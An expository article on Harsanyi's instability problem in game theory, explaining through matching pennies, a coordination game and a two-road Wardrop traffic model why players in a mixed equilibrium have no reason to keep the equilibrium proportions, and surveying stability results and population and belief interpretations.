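# Harsanyi's instability problem and equilibria with tied best responses

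## Mixed strategies and why equilibrium makes options tie

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. Some of these situations have no equilibrium unless participants pick at random, in exact proportions, among options that pay them equally well. In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi pointed out that participants have no self-interested reason to keep to those proportions, a difficulty now called Harsanyi's instability problem. The equal payoffs follow from the definition of equilibrium, so they occur whenever a participant chooses at random in equilibrium.

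### Games and equilibria

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a game as having a finite set of players, each with a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function. A pure strategy is a single option, such as showing heads. A player's payoff function assigns a number to every combination of options the players might choose, with higher numbers for outcomes that player likes better. The players act independently, without forming coalitions.

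A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each of a player's options, adding up to 1. A pure strategy is the special case in which one option has probability 1. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare strategies by expected payoff, which is the sum of each outcome's payoff multiplied by its probability. Payoffs must therefore represent more than a ranking of outcomes. In an example from Osborne's textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (2004), a person prefers a to b and b to c, and is indifferent between having b for certain and tossing a coin between a and c. The payoff of b must then be exactly halfway between those of a and c.

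A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other, given what the other players do. A player can have several. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by deviating alone. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, explain the idea by supposing that there is an established way of playing the game. They reason that, to avoid defeating itself, it should leave a rational player who knows of it with no incentive to do something else.

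Having no incentive to deviate from an equilibrium is weaker than having a reason to comply with it. A strict equilibrium gives each player such a reason, because each player's strategy is the only best response and any deviation would lower that player's payoff. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, notes that strict equilibria always consist of pure strategies and that some games have no strict equilibrium. Nash proved that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but this holds only if players may use mixed strategies.

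### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the standard example of a game that needs mixed strategies. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the coins match and loses a dollar to player 2 if they differ. In the table, player 1 chooses the row and player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

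No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in every cell the loser would rather have shown the other side. So let player 2 show heads with probability q. Heads then pays player 1

q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−1) = 2q − 1,

and tails pays 1 − 2q. Heads is better if q is above 1/2, tails is better if q is below 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 both pay 0. For player 2 the preferences run the other way: if player 1 shows heads with probability p, heads pays player 2 the amount 1 − 2p and tails pays 2p − 1.

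If q were above 1/2, player 1's only best response would be to always play heads. Player 2's only best response to that would be to always play tails, which would make q 0, a contradiction. A q below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, as does any p other than 1/2. In the only equilibrium, both players play heads with probability 1/2, and each has an expected payoff of 0.

At q = 1/2, though, player 1's expected payoff is 0 whatever p is, so every p is a best response. Player 1 does equally well playing heads half the time, nine times in ten, or every time.

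### The indifference condition

This holds in every game. Fix what the other players do, and take a player who uses several options with positive probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₖ. Write E₁, E₂, …, Eₖ for the expected payoffs of those options. The mixed strategy as a whole pays

p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + … + pₖEₖ,

which is a weighted average of the E's. If the E's are not all equal, the largest of them is above the average, and the player would do better to take that option every time. The mixture was then not a best response. So in equilibrium every option that a player uses must pay the same, and no unused option can pay more, since the player would switch to it.

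The converse is also true. If the used options all have the same payoff and no unused option has a higher one, then any other mixture's payoff is an average of payoffs no higher than that, so it cannot do better. Nash gave this as a necessary and sufficient condition for equilibrium, and Osborne uses it as the everyday tool for checking a proposed solution. The requirement that the used options tie is commonly called the indifference condition.

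Options are tied when they are all best responses and so have the same expected payoff. The proof shows that a player who gives positive probability to more than one option in equilibrium is always choosing among tied options. Every mixture of those options is then also a best response. A strict equilibrium must therefore be pure, because each player has only one best response in it.

An option that a player never uses can also tie with the ones the player does use. Osborne works through a game in which each player has three options and uses two. Player 1's two used options yield 5/3 each, and the unused one yields 4/3. Player 2's three options all yield 5/2, including the one that player 2 never uses.

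### A coordination game, and whose payoffs fix the probabilities

If a player's own payoffs don't determine the right probabilities, something else must, and we can use a second game to see what. Two players each choose A or B. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 chooses A with probability q, player 1 gets 2q on average from A and 1 − q from B. These are equal when q = 1/3. If q is above 1/3, player 1's only best response is A, and player 2's only best response to A is also A, so both end up at A. If q is below 1/3, both end up at B by the same reasoning. If q is 1/3, player 1 may mix, but player 2 is willing to mix only if player 1 also chooses A with probability 1/3.

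The game therefore has three equilibria. Both-A and both-B are strict, since a player who deviates alone drops from 2 to 0 in the first and from 1 to 0 in the second. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. They meet at A one time in nine, meet at B four times in nine and miss each other the other four. Each player's expected payoff is 2/3, which is lower than in either pure equilibrium.

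The better option gets the smaller probability because each player's probabilities have to make the other player indifferent. The probability of 1/3 in player 2's strategy thus depends on *player 1's* payoffs. If player 1's payoff from meeting at A rises from 2 to 5 and player 2's payoffs stay the same, player 1 is indifferent when 5q = 1 − q, so q falls to 1/6. Player 2 is still indifferent when 2p = 1 − p, so p stays at 1/3. Making A more valuable to player 1 therefore halves how often player 2 chooses it, without changing how often player 1 does.

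The equilibrium conditions require only that the probabilities give neither player a reason to change. Osborne is explicit that, in the theory, players do not choose their probabilities in order to keep the other side indifferent.

### Two roads and Wardrop equilibrium

Ties of this kind also arise when nobody randomizes, and researchers have studied them most closely in road traffic. Suppose drivers travel between the same two places every day and can take either of two roads. The model treats the drivers as a continuum of total size 1, so each is too small to affect the traffic alone. If a share x takes road 1 and the remaining 1 − x take road 2, the trip lasts, say, 2x hours on road 1 and 1 − x hours on road 2.

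If x is below 1/3, road 1 is faster and drivers on road 2 would gain by switching. The reverse is true if x is above 1/3. At x = 1/3, both roads have a travel time of 2/3, so nobody gains by switching.

In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), the British traffic researcher Wardrop took up the general problem of how traffic divides among routes. Which route is quickest depends on how vehicles are spread across the routes, which complicated planners' common assumption that every vehicle takes the quickest one. Wardrop proposed that journey times on all the routes in use would be equal, and less than a single vehicle would need on any unused route. He argued that traffic would probably settle where "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route". Transport researchers now call this pattern a Wardrop equilibrium. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses,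 2010) gives the modern definition, which is slightly looser than Wardrop's. Every used route must have the lowest cost available, but an unused route may have the same cost. The used routes must therefore tie, which is the indifference condition again with costs in place of payoffs.

Correa and Stier-Moses also describe a method for finding the equilibrium, which goes back to Martin Beckmann and colleagues in the 1950s. The equilibrium is the split that minimizes a total over all roads, found by adding up each road's cost as its traffic builds from zero to its actual level. For the two roads here, the total is x² + (1 − x)²/2, and its slope, 2x − (1 − x), is zero at x = 1/3. The method shows that an equilibrium always exists when costs are continuous and do not fall as traffic grows, and that the traffic on each road is unique if costs strictly rise.

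Wardrop had a second criterion, the split that minimizes the average journey time. In this example the average is 2x² + (1 − x)², which is lowest at x = 1/3, the same split as in equilibrium. The two criteria agree here because each road's journey time is proportional to its traffic, but in general they can give very different average times. Correa and Stier-Moses give a case in which one road always takes 1 unit of time and the other takes a time equal to a high power of its share of the traffic. In equilibrium everyone uses the second road and takes 1 unit, although diverting a small fraction to the first would bring the average close to 0.

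The equation 2x = 1 − x also appeared in the coordination game, but its two sides were payoffs there and are costs here, so the incentives near the tie are reversed. When a few extra drivers take road 1, its cost rises and drivers have a reason to leave it. In the coordination game, a little extra probability on A by one player raises the other's payoff from A and gives them a reason to choose it.

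### Population shares as probabilities

*Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational* (Li, Wang and Nie, 2023) treats a one-to-two split of drivers between equally fast routes as a mixed strategy with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. This is correct for computing travel times, even though each driver may take the same road every day. If every driver independently picks road 1 with probability 1/3, then by the law of large numbers the share on road 1 is close to 1/3 when there are many drivers. The share typically differs from 1/3 by about 5 percentage points with 100 drivers, by about half a point with 10,000, and not at all with a continuum. Conversely, if a third of the drivers always take road 1, a driver picked at random is on road 1 with probability 1/3.

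The same goes for games between pairs. As Osborne points out, someone who meets a random opponent in matching pennies faces the same odds whether all opponents toss fair coins or half of them always show heads and half always show tails. Nash had already described equilibrium in terms of populations in his 1950 doctoral thesis, and *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) brought those passages back to attention. In Nash's account, each position in the game has its own population of participants, and the frequency of each option in that population serves as its probability.

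The equivalence is exact for a continuum of drivers but only approximate for a finite number, where the tie can disappear. Suppose 100 of 300 drivers take road 1 and the rest take road 2. A driver who moves from road 2 to road 1 becomes the 101st there, and their travel time rises from 200/300 to 202/300. A driver who moves the other way has a travel time of 201/300. Either switch makes the trip slightly longer, so this fixed assignment is a strict equilibrium, with no tied best responses. The same 300 drivers also have an equilibrium in which each takes road 1 with probability 298/897, just under a third, and there the two roads tie exactly. As the number of drivers grows, the extra travel time from leaving the fixed assignment shrinks towards zero. Correa and Stier-Moses cite a proof that the equilibria of traffic games with finitely many drivers approach the Wardrop equilibrium as that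 number grows.

In the coordination game a finite population does worse than that. Suppose 30 people meet in random pairs, with 10 always choosing A and 20 always choosing B. Nobody meets themselves, so an A-chooser meets another A-chooser with probability 9/29, which is below 1/3, and would do better with B. A B-chooser meets an A-chooser with probability 10/29, which is above 1/3, and would do better with A. No other split between A and B leaves both groups content either. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) shows that in games with two players and two options, a mixed equilibrium has a counterpart in finite populations exactly when it is neutrally stable, meaning roughly that a small group of newcomers who play differently cannot do better than the incumbents. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game fails that test because newcomers who all choose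 A do very well against each other. Both groups face a probability of exactly 1/3 only in an infinite population, where leaving oneself out doesn't change the odds.

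## How arbitrary tie-breaking undoes an equilibrium

Harsanyi described the problem in 1973. A player whose equilibrium strategy is mixed, and who expects everyone else to keep to their equilibrium strategies, can switch to any one of the tied options, or mix them in other proportions, and lose nothing. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) derives the same conclusion from the indifference condition.

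Arbitrary tie-breaking also affects what the other players can expect. In matching pennies, player 1 has no reason to show heads exactly half the time, and player 2 can work this out. So player 2 has no particular reason to expect heads with probability 1/2, and with any other expectation, one side of the coin is strictly better for player 2. The equilibrium therefore depends on each player holding an exact belief about the other, although nothing in the other's payoffs makes that belief true. This problem doesn't arise in a strict equilibrium, such as both players choosing A in the coordination game. A player who alone switches away from A drops from 2 to 0, so the other player can count on A.

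Harsanyi returned to the problem with the German economist Reinhard Selten in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), which set out to select a single equilibrium as the solution of each non-cooperative game. Li and colleagues report that Section 1.6 of the book identifies the instability as one of the main difficulties with the equilibrium concept. A theory of equilibrium selection can't avoid this difficulty by selecting better equilibria, because some games, such as matching pennies, have only a mixed equilibrium, and a rational player has no reason to follow the mixed strategy.

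Players have no reason to leave the equilibrium either, so it is fair to ask why they would. Stahl (1988) took up the subject in *On the instability of mixed-strategy Nash equilibria*, and Gilboa and Matsui (1991) considered it for large populations in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*. In such a population, a mixed equilibrium requires a certain share of people to choose each option, though everyone is indifferent. Even if everyone is perfectly rational and the population starts at the equilibrium, Gilboa and Matsui write, "there is no compelling reason to believe it would stay there". They think it at least as likely that the population moves away while every individual keeps choosing optimally.

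### From a tie to a strict preference

In the equilibrium of the two-road game, a third of the drivers take road 1, and the trip takes 40 minutes on either road. Suppose every driver chooses by tossing a fair coin. No driver is making a mistake, since both roads took 40 minutes when the driver decided. But the coins send half the drivers to road 1, where the trip now takes 60 minutes, while road 2 takes 30. The roads are no longer tied, and any driver on road 1 would gain by switching.

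A tie-breaking rule determines which of the tied options a player takes. Drivers might flip a coin, or take the first or last road listed on a map. The table gives the resulting journey times in hours.

| Tie-breaking rule | Share on road 1 | Road 1 | Road 2 | Average driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium shares | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| First road listed | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
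| Last road listed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(The zeros arise because an empty road takes no time in this simple model.) Every rule except the first makes the average driver worse off, but no driver loses anything by their own deviation, because one driver in a continuum has no effect on traffic. The drivers on road 1 are stuck for two hours because of what all the others did.

The breakdown doesn't need everyone to take part. Let a share m of the drivers decide afresh, drawn evenly from both roads, and let their rule send a fraction θ of them to road 1. A third of them were there before, so the new share on road 1 is

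x = 1/3 + m(θ − 1/3),

and road 1 becomes slower than road 2 by

2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1 = m(3θ − 1) hours.

If a tenth of the drivers toss coins, m is 0.1 and θ is 1/2. Road 1 then carries 35% of the traffic and is slower by 0.05 hours, or three minutes. The travel times are equal only if nobody decides afresh or θ is exactly 1/3. If drivers use different rules, θ is the average over all of them. For example, if half of those deciding take the first road listed and half take the last, the effect is the same as if they had all tossed coins.

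It would be a coincidence if θ equaled 1/3. That number depends on how quickly each road slows down as it fills, which has nothing to do with the order of roads on a map, the scenery or a driver's habit of turning left. In a game between two players, the coincidence would be even more surprising, because the correct probabilities for one player depend on the *other* player's payoffs, which someone choosing between tied options may not even know.

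### What happens once players move to better options

Once the tie is gone, players have strict preferences again and presumably act on them. The consequences differ greatly between the three example games and also depend on how many players move at once.

In the coordination game, once play leaves the mixed equilibrium, switching to better options moves it further away. Suppose there are two large groups, one for each player's role, and people from one group meet people from the other at random. In the mixed equilibrium, a third of each group chooses A, and the expected payoff is 2/3 each. If everyone tosses a coin instead, half choose A, which makes A worth 1 and B worth 1/2. Everyone then prefers A, so both groups end at the both-A equilibrium with a payoff of 2 each. Here the arbitrary tie-breaking destroys an equilibrium and leaves everyone better off. If everyone had instead chosen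 the last option listed, both groups would have gone straight to both-B, with a payoff of 1 each.

A much smaller shift has the same effect. If the share choosing A rises from a third to 34% in both groups, the expected payoff is 0.68 from A and 0.66 from B. More people then switch to A, which widens the gap and attracts still more. Gilboa and Matsui use a coordination game to make the point that once behavior drifts towards one of the pure equilibria and people notice, they are likely to follow. Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, extend this result to the class of games in which one player's move to a higher action makes a higher action more attractive to the others.

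The two groups may break the tie in opposite ways, with everyone in the first choosing A and everyone in the second choosing B. If both groups then switch at once, they swap options and still fail to match, and this could repeat forever. If only a few people switch at a time, the groups end up choosing the same option. By the time a third of the second group has moved to A, two thirds of the first group are still choosing A, and from then on A is better for both groups.

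Recent work finds that populations can stay in a mixed state when people know less about how others behave. *Stable miscoordination* shows that the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game can be stable when only some people in each group judge the other group's behavior from a small sample. *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* (2025) reports a similar result for the hawk–dove game, a contest in which each side wants the other to back down but would rather back down than fight. In earlier studies of this game, two populations converged to a pure equilibrium from almost any starting point. When people instead revise their choices after trying each option a few times, play often settles in a state where both options remain in use. So the movement away from the mixed equilibrium in the coordination game depends on people observing the current shares fairly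 accurately.

In matching pennies, by contrast, breaking ties with a fair coin preserves the equilibrium, because the equilibrium probabilities are 1/2. But if player 1 always shows heads while player 2 still tosses a coin, player 1's expected payoff is still 0, as Harsanyi's argument requires, and player 2 can now win every time by showing tails. Player 1 then does strictly better by switching to tails, which gives player 2 a reason to switch to heads, and then player 1 a reason to return to heads, so play keeps cycling through all four cells of the table.

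That is for two individuals who each change their whole strategy. The result for large groups who revise gradually is almost the opposite. Let p be the share of the first group showing heads and q the share of the second, and suppose that people revise at a steady rate of 1 per unit of time, each taking the currently better side of the coin. If p and q are both above 1/2, the first group is moving towards heads, so p rises at the rate 1 − p, and the second group is moving towards tails, so q falls at the rate q. The two shares' combined distance from equilibrium is

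D = (p − 1/2) + (q − 1/2) = p + q − 1,

and it changes at the rate (1 − p) − q, which is −D. The same calculation works whichever sides of 1/2 the shares are on, with D as the sum of the absolute distances. The shares still circle around the equilibrium, but D shrinks exponentially, so they spiral in.

Gilboa and Matsui study a process like this one, except that people can't see the current shares exactly. At each moment a small portion of every group switches to a best response, either to the actual state of play or to one very close to it. They call an equilibrium socially stable if, as these errors become vanishingly small, the process can't lead from it to any other state. Every strict equilibrium is socially stable, and so is the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, which is not strict. *Stability Of Mixed Equilibria* (Gorodeisky, 2005) obtains a related result for finite populations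 that follow best responses with some randomness. In two-player games with two options each and a single equilibrium, in which both players mix, that equilibrium is the only stable outcome when the populations are large, but all strategies may be stable when they are small.

These results do not supply the missing incentive, because people in Gilboa and Matsui's model can still choose either side of the coin arbitrarily when the two are tied. But only a few people choose at any one moment, so their choices shift the share of people on each side very slightly before one side becomes strictly better. The next few people then choose that side, which moves the shares back toward the tie.

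A population can leave an equilibrium for good even when it moves gradually. Gilboa and Matsui show this with a game that has three options, L, C and R, and a single mixed equilibrium with a cycle around it. When 40% of people choose L, 50% C and 10% R, the best response changes from L to R, and people drift towards R until the shares are 16%, 20% and 64%. Then C becomes the best response, and the shares move to 4%, 80% and 16%. After that L is best, and the shares return to their starting values. A population that starts exactly at the equilibrium can reach this cycle however small the errors of perception are, and once there it does not return. Gilboa and Matsui take this as a criticism of Nash equilibrium as a tool for studying large populations.

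After a disturbance on the two roads, drivers have a reason to move back toward equilibrium, because the road that gained traffic is now slower. How close they get depends on how many switch. If the drivers start at the coin-toss split, with half on each road, and everyone on the slower road, Road 1, switches the next day, Road 1 will be empty. All the drivers will then take it the following day and leave it the day after, and traffic will alternate between these extremes indefinitely.

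If half of the drivers on the slower road switch each day, the share on road 1 goes from 50% to 25%, then 62.5%, 31.3% and 65.6%. It ends up alternating between almost exactly 1/3 and 2/3. Every other day the traffic is very nearly in equilibrium, but the share on road 1 is always slightly too low, so road 1 is faster by a few seconds and half the drivers on road 2 switch to it. The swings are smaller when fewer drivers switch. With a tenth of them switching, the share eventually stays between 30% and 40%, and with a hundredth it stays between 33% and 34%.

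The drivers can also return exactly to equilibrium. If a third of the drivers on road 1, the slower road, switch on the first day, its share of the traffic falls from 50% to 33⅓%. But then the roads tie again, and the drivers have no reason to prefer either one. If they all toss coins again, half of them will be on road 1 the next day.

### Local stability, global stability and Harsanyi's instability

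Because "stable" has several meanings, Li and colleagues distinguish three properties. An equilibrium is locally stable if play returns to it after a small disturbance. It is globally stable if play reaches it from any starting point, which implies local stability. It has Harsanyi's instability if players can deviate from it without penalty.

Martin Beckmann and colleagues were concerned with the first two in their 1956 work on traffic. According to Li and colleagues, Beckmann's group argued that an equilibrium without stability would be an extreme state that rarely occurred. They suggested that drivers looking for better routes would rely on conditions in the preceding period, and they guessed that traffic would reach equilibrium from any starting point if the fraction of drivers searching fell over time. The swings on the two roads show why that fraction matters.

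An equilibrium can have some of the three properties and lack others. The table below applies when small numbers of people revise their choices at a time and take whichever option is currently better.

| Equilibrium | Locally stable | Globally stable | Harsanyi's instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game, both-A | yes | no | absent |
| Coordination game, mixed | no | no | present |
| Matching pennies | yes | yes | present |
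| Two roads | yes | yes | present |

Both-A is not globally stable, because groups that start near both-B stay there. But it is the only equilibrium in the table that players have a positive reason to keep to. Players can reach the equilibria of matching pennies and the two roads from any starting point, but once there, a player loses nothing by switching to something else.

The first two properties depend on an assumption about how people react to their incentives, while Harsanyi's instability depends only on the incentives. *Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2020) makes the same distinction between dynamic stability, which requires an assumption about how players react, and static stability, which does not. Faster adjustment can therefore change a "yes" to a "no" in the middle columns of the table, but it can't change the last column. In the two-road example, this happens when everyone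 on the slower road switches at once.

A proof of global stability may not solve Harsanyi's instability problem. Li and colleagues describe a well-known 1984 traffic model by the British mathematician Michael Smith, in which drivers move from slower routes to faster ones. The rate of movement between two routes is proportional to the number of drivers on the slower one times the difference in journey time. Smith proved that traffic then reaches a Wardrop equilibrium from any starting point, provided that costs respond to traffic in a suitably regular way. But when two routes are equally fast, the rate is zero, so the model assumes that nobody switches between them. Harsanyi found no reason for players to behave this way.

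A more general test of stability makes the same assumption. *The Index +1 Principle* (McLennan, 2016) assigns each equilibrium an integer called its index, which in the simplest cases is +1 or −1. For a function of one variable, the index is +1 where the graph crosses the diagonal from above to below, and −1 where it crosses from below to above. The indices of a game's equilibria add up to +1. In the coordination game, the two strict equilibria each have index +1, so the mixed one must have index −1. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so its index is +1.

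McLennan argues that an isolated equilibrium with index −1 will not keep recurring in practice, because no natural process of adjustment can make it stable. This agrees with economists' usual rejection of the mixed equilibrium in the "battle of the sexes", a coordination game in which the players disagree about which meeting place is better. An index of +1 is necessary for stability but doesn't guarantee it. For games, McLennan counts a process as natural only if players never move in a direction that lowers their payoff, and if play comes to rest at every Nash equilibrium and nowhere else. The second requirement already rules out arbitrary movement at a tie. So the index helps distinguish the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game from that of matching pennies, but it can't show that players at either one would stay there.

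### When ties do no harm

Many ties are harmless, for example when the way a player breaks a tie doesn't affect anyone else's payoff. If both roads took 40 minutes regardless of traffic, every split of drivers between them would be an equilibrium, so drivers could choose however they liked.

A network can have harmless ties even when its roads get congested. Suppose drivers must cross a bridge halfway to work. They can take a northern or a southern road to the bridge and then an eastern or a western road from it, and journey times rise with traffic in the same way on all four roads. In equilibrium each road carries half the drivers. This happens if a quarter of the drivers take each of the four possible routes, but also if half take the northern and then the eastern road while the rest take the southern and then the western. Every road has the same traffic in both cases, so the difference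 doesn't affect anyone's journey time. As Li and colleagues note, networks often have many equilibrium patterns of route choice that produce the same traffic on each road. Tie-breaking among those patterns is harmless, but a rule that sent 60% of the drivers along the northern road would not be.

Arbitrary tie-breaking can also be harmless when it affects other players' payoffs, as long as it doesn't change what they want to do. Suppose player 2 in the coordination game gets the same payoff whatever happens, while player 1's payoffs stay as they were. Player 1's best response is A whenever player 2 chooses A with a probability above 1/3. Player 1 will therefore choose A whether player 2 tosses a coin or always chooses A, though player 1's expected payoff is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. The equilibrium fails only if player 2's rule gives A a probability below 1/3. Matching pennies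 and the two-road example have no such margin, because all the players or drivers are indifferent at once and any shift in the proportions creates a strict preference.

In the remaining case, the rule happens to reproduce the equilibrium proportions. Coin flips do this in matching pennies and would do it on two identical roads. For the roads with a one-to-two split, drivers born from January to April could take road 1 and everyone else road 2, which would come close to the right shares if births are spread evenly over the year. Drivers would have no reason to follow the birthday rule, but following it would do no harm.

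With a finite number of drivers, a fixed assignment like this can even carry a penalty for deviating. In the earlier example, with 100 drivers on road 1 and 200 on road 2, a driver loses only 24 seconds by moving to road 1 and 12 by moving to road 2. With 300,000 drivers split in the same proportions, the larger penalty is about a fortieth of a second. The equilibrium is still strict mathematically, but a driver who cares at all about the view would ignore such a small penalty.

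Independent mixing has another limitation when numbers are finite, which is that the roads rarely tie on the day. Suppose each of 300 drivers takes road 1 with probability 1/3, as the equilibrium very nearly requires. The expected number on road 1 is 100, with a standard deviation of

√(300 · 1/3 · 2/3) ≈ 8.2 drivers.

The number of drivers on road 1 will be within roughly 8 of 100 on about two days in three, and exactly 100 on only about one day in twenty. With 108 drivers on road 1, the trip takes 0.72 hours on that road and 0.64 on road 2, a difference of nearly five minutes. So one road is usually faster even if every driver mixes perfectly. Arbitrary tie-breaking can cause a much larger departure from equilibrium. If drivers flipped fair coins, about 150 would take road 1, some six standard deviations above the equilibrium number.

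Whether the daily variation does any harm depends on how drivers interpret it. Before anyone sets out, the two roads have the same expected journey time. A driver who knows that the others will choose at random again tomorrow learns nothing useful from today's count and remains indifferent. But a driver who takes today's journey times as a forecast will prefer road 2 after a day with 108 drivers on road 1. If all 300 reason that way, they will all take road 2 the next morning, and the trip will take an hour.

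## Replies that leave the tie in place

Several replies to Harsanyi accept that the tied options have exactly equal payoffs but deny that this rules out the equilibrium. Some reinterpret the probabilities so that players need neither randomize nor have a reason to. Others make an assumption about what people do when they are indifferent.

### Shares of a population

In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), the economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that players consult a random device, because people like to have a reason for what they do and seldom let a lottery decide. The population reading in Nash's 1950 thesis avoids this objection, because each person uses one option and only the population as a whole is mixed. Nash assumed only that these people gathered experience of how well each option did, not that they understood the whole game. Van Damme describes them as myopic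 players who learn over time.

For Hillas and Kohlberg, a distribution of choices is self-enforcing on this reading if people take past choices as a guide to what others will do, and their best responses "would (could)" then lead to a similar distribution in the next round. Harsanyi's problem lies in the difference between "would" and "could". If everyone in the coordination game has been choosing A, best responses would lead everyone to choose A again. If a third of drivers have been taking road 1, best responses could reproduce the one-to-two split, but they could also produce any other split.

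Habit may keep established drivers where they are, but it can't tell newcomers where to go. Suppose that 1% of the drivers on each road retire every day, and their replacements toss fair coins. If nobody else reacted, the share on road 1 after 100 days would be

1/2 − (1/6) · 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.44,

and the trip would take 53 minutes on road 1 and 34 on road 2. In practice, some established drivers would switch to road 2 long before that. So what holds the shares in place is the response of drivers once the tie has broken. While the roads are tied, nothing holds them.

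The population reading also requires a large group of players, so it doesn't apply to two people who know each other and will play matching pennies once. The players must be anonymous too, because if each person always shows the same side, anyone who recognizes an opponent can win every time.

### What the other player expects

A probability can also describe one person's uncertainty about another. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies*, noted that game theorists had usually assumed that mixed strategies use an objective random device, such as a coin or a roulette wheel, whose probabilities everyone agrees on. With a subjective device, people may disagree about the probabilities. For example, player 1 might show heads if it rained in Lisbon yesterday, and player 2 might disagree about how likely that was.

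Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, use a reading that needs no device at all. Each player chooses a definite option, and the mixed strategy is the other player's conjecture about what that option will be. They prove the following for games with two players. Suppose that each player knows

- both players' payoff functions,
- that both players are rational, meaning that they maximize expected payoff given their beliefs, and
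- both players' conjectures.

Then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Here, knowing something means giving it probability 1. Neither player has to know that the other knows any of this.

Player 2 knows that player 1 is rational, and knows player 1's payoffs and conjecture, so any option that player 2 thinks player 1 might choose must be a best response to that conjecture. The same is true with the players reversed. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other conjecture, which is the condition for equilibrium.

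In matching pennies, suppose player 2 expects player 1 to show heads with probability 0.6. Player 2's best response is tails. Player 1 knows this, so player 1 expects tails for certain and will show tails to match it. But player 2 also knows what player 1 expects, and so can't expect heads with probability 0.6. This reasoning rules out all conjectures except those in which each player expects the other to show heads with probability 1/2.

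The conditions are stricter with three or more players. The players' conjectures must be common knowledge, so everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The players must also have a common prior, meaning their beliefs differ only because they have different information.

Aumann and Brandenburger give a three-player example in which mutual knowledge of the conjectures is no longer enough. Two people play matching pennies, and a third chooses between a certain payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match. In the only Nash equilibrium the bet is worth 1.5, so the third player declines it. But the third player may think that each coin is equally likely to be heads or tails and that a match is three times as likely as a mismatch. The bet is then worth 2.25 and a rational player takes it, even though everyone knows everyone else's conjectures. Critics have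 found Aumann and Brandenburger's common-knowledge assumptions unrealistic, and *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (Brandl and Brandt, 2023) cites three later papers that reach the same results with somewhat weaker ones.

Under the belief reading, the direct answer to Harsanyi is that player 1 doesn't have to keep to any proportions and can show heads for any reason or none. The equilibrium condition applies to player 2's expectation, and player 1's choice doesn't disturb that expectation as long as player 2 can't foresee the choice.

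The difficulty is now to explain the players' beliefs, such as why player 2 should expect heads with probability 1/2. The theorem assumes that the players know each other's conjectures, and Aumann and Brandenburger acknowledge that their framework describes what people do and believe without explaining it: "Not 'why,' not 'should,' just what." They suggest how someone might come to know another person's conjecture. A car salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and a customer may know those statistics and therefore know what the salesman expects. But the statistics record what earlier customers did. If those customers were indifferent between two ways of bargaining, we still have to explain what kept the shares of each in the right proportion.

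Hillas and Kohlberg describe a different route to equilibrium beliefs, starting from players who know only the rules of the game. Since the players have the same information, one can argue that they should form the same assessment of how each of them will choose. A player who works out what the others would conclude from that assessment must also find no reason to revise it. This argument is fairly good in matching pennies, where only one assessment meets that condition, but weaker in the coordination game, where three do.

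Even a unique assessment doesn't determine what a player should do. Hillas and Kohlberg think it shouldn't, because if rational deduction led to a definite choice in a game with no pure equilibrium, the opponent could make the same deduction and exploit it. The assessment still gives the value of the game to each player, which is 0 in matching pennies. Their view seems right for a single game between two people, but it means the theory predicts very little about behavior. Although player 2 would presumably notice eventually, player 1 could show heads every time the game was played without contradicting the theorem.

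This is a serious limitation in the two-roads example. Every driver may expect a third of the others to take road 1, and all of them may still take it, since both roads look equally good. The expectations are in equilibrium, but the trip takes two hours. In matching pennies, a single play of heads is consistent with an expectation of 1/2, but drivers who expected a third of the others on road 1 could not attribute the whole population's being there to chance.

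The Encyclopedia.com entry *Game Theory* describes conjectures as depending on private information that the model leaves unspecified. Rubinstein objected to this view. If the information affects payoffs, it belongs in the model. If it doesn't, it is hard to see why a player would deliberately act on it, and the resulting behavior is fragile because its frequencies change with the outside factor. Population shares are fragile in the same way. If drivers choose their road by month of birth, they will stay in the right proportions only while the pattern of births stays the same. Harsanyi's own solution, purification, puts the private information into the game as small differences in payoffs.

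### Mixing to keep a secret

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded modern game theory, thought that players had a positive reason to mix. Mixing conceals a player's choice even from an opponent who has worked out the player's whole strategy.

Suppose player 2 in matching pennies discovers the probability p with which player 1 will show heads, though not how the coin will land. Player 2 shows tails if p is above 1/2 and heads if it is below. Player 1's expected payoff is then

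−|2p − 1|,

which is −1 for a player who always shows the same side, −0.2 at p = 0.6, and 0 at p = 1/2. A fair coin is the only strategy that player 1 can afford to have discovered.

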